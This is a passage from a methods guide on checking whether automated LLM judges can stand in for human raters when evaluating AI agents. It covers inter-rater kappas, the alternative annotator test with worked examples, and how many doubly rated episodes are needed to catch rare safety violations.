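Automated judges often repeat their own verdicts more reliably than people do. In the drug-discovery study, the experts rated five of the answers twice, and their two ratings matched 82% of the time, with a weighted kappa of 0.69. The weighted kappa between different experts was 0.59, so much of their disagreement seems to come from individual experts being inconsistent. Three runs of Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.91.

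Agreement between the experts also varied across the four qualities, with Fleiss's kappas from 0.12 to 0.63. The pooled kappa of 0.54 partly reflects differences between the qualities. One expert marked the agent as failing to stay within its intended role in 1 of 30 answers, while another did so in 13. An automated judge that agrees with the majority on this quality is matching one interpretation of an unclear rule.

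*On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (Zhao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to label 947,383 agent steps with the ten actions described earlier, such as planning. To check the model, one person labelled 56 steps from eight episodes. The overall kappa between the person and the model was 0.30, and the values for individual actions ranged from −0.16 to 0.43. The person found 13 steps in which the agent used its memory, while the model found none.

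The researchers used the labels to measure two traits, "planful" and "deliberate", which depend mainly on the planning and reasoning labels. The kappas for those labels were only 0.22 and 0.14. The behavioural measures they kept were still very stable, with reliabilities of 0.85 to 0.98 when they split each agent's episodes on a task into two halves. But a labeller that always mistakes routine comments for planning would also produce stable measures. The differences between agents may be real, but the human check gives little support for calling the traits "planful" and "deliberate".

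With one annotator and 56 steps, it is also unclear whether the person or the model was wrong. In the earlier study, two people labelling with the same ten action categories agreed with a kappa of 0.81, so the categories seem usable. But they labelled quotes that someone had already selected, which is easier.

In *Logarithmic Scores, Power-Law Discoveries*, Jung and Na (2026) tested whether AI judges differ from people more than people differ from each other. Their 32 AI judges, each with an invented personality and background, chatted with an AI assistant and scored it from 0 to 1. They recruited 50 people to do the same on 15 tasks. Removing incomplete and duplicate submissions left 43 people and 86 conversations.

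A person's score differed from an automated judge's by 0.188 on average, and from another person's by 0.201. The researchers ran an equivalence test, which requires evidence that the gap between these two averages is smaller than a chosen margin. This is better than reporting no significant difference, because a small study can easily miss a real one. The 90% interval for the gap was −0.038 to 0.012, within the margin of 0.05.

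However, a judge can do well on this measure without telling good conversations from bad. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, a judge that gave every conversation 0.77, the average human score, would differ from the human scores by only about 0.15. Each person also rated their own conversation, so the variation in human scores partly reflects differences in what the assistant said to them.

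A better test is whether people and judges agree on which tasks are difficult for the assistant. In Jung and Na's published results, the average human and judge scores for each task correlate at only about 0.22. With 15 tasks and between three and ten human conversations per task, this figure is too imprecise to show much either way. When the researchers repeated one task with all 32 judges, the judges' first and second scores correlated at 0.003, although the panel's average changed by only 0.03. The panel may be useful for estimating an average, but a single judge's first score on that task did almost nothing to predict its second.

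### The alternative annotator test

Nitay Calderon, Roi Reichart and Rotem Dror proposed the *alternative annotator test* in 2025. It turns the leave-one-out comparison into a decision about whether a judge can replace a human rater, and it needs at least three people who have rated the same items. In an agent study, it works as follows:

1. Leave out one rater.
2. For each episode, record whether the judge or that rater is closer to the remaining raters. A tie counts for both.
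3. Calculate the share of episodes that each of them wins or ties.
4. Test whether the judge's share is less than a margin ε below the rater's.
5. Repeat for every rater. The judge passes if it succeeds against at least half of them.

The margin allows for the judge being cheaper than human raters. The suggested values are 0.2 when the judge replaces experts and 0.1 when it replaces crowdworkers, because experts cost more.

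Suppose the judge and the left-out rater tie on 80 of 100 episodes, the judge is closer on 8 and the rater is closer on 12. The judge then does at least as well as the rater on 88% of episodes, and the rater does at least as well as the judge on 92%. The gap is 4 points, with a standard error of about 4.5, which is small enough to rule out a deficit of 20 points but not one of 10. This judge would therefore pass against an expert, where the margin is 20 points, but not against a crowdworker with the same scores, where it is 10. Passing with the larger margin does not mean that the judge is as good as an expert.

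Ties make the test unsuitable for rare misbehaviour. Suppose 5 of 100 episodes contain a safety violation, and all three raters catch all five, but the judge marks every episode as safe. The judge ties on 95 episodes and loses on five, so it still passes with either margin. Running the test separately on the episodes with violations would reveal the failure.

### How many episodes to rate twice

Each episode in the check needs at least two independent human ratings, since one rating can't separate the judge's errors from the rater's. With pass-or-fail verdicts, the analyst can treat one rater as the reference and compare the judge with the other. Only episodes on which the judge and the second rater differ affect the result. If they differ on a share *d* of episodes, the number of doubly rated episodes needed to show that the judge trails the rater by less than a margin *m* is approximately

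***n* = 6.2 × *d* / *m*²**

Suppose the judge and the rater are equally good and differ on 20% of episodes. A one-sided test at the 5% level then needs 124 episodes for 80% power with a margin of 10 percentage points, and 496 with a margin of 5. With 50 episodes, the smallest margin that gives the same power is about 16 points. The ratings should come from many people, not two.

For rare misbehaviour, the number of violations in the sample matters more than the number of episodes. Estimating a miss rate of about 20% to within 10 points takes around 60 violations. If only 1% of episodes contain one, a random sample would need about 6,000 episodes. An approach that needs fewer ratings is to have people rate most of the episodes the judge flagged and a random sample of those it cleared, then weight the results to match the full set. The cleared episodes are needed because they contain the violations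 the judge missed.

The team should choose its subgroups before seeing the results. Task type is an obvious choice given the iOSWorld results. Each agent in the comparison should also be a subgroup, because a judge that is stricter with one agent can reverse a ranking. In Ma and colleagues' study, a Qwen judge scored Qwen agents 6.8 points higher than a Gemini judge did, but scored other agents only 1.3 points higher. The team should also look separately at long episodes and at episodes on which human raters disagreed.

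About 50 episodes per subgroup are enough to measure an agreement rate of 85% to within 10 points. Jang and colleagues checked 32 episodes from each of two other agents and found kappas of 0.49 and 0.60, well below the 0.77 for Opus 4.6, but with samples that small, the differences could be due to chance. Each new agent needs a new check, because its mistakes may be of a kind new to the judge. The automated judge for the Remote Labor Index, tuned on older agents, inflated the success rates of two newer ones by more than a factor of two.
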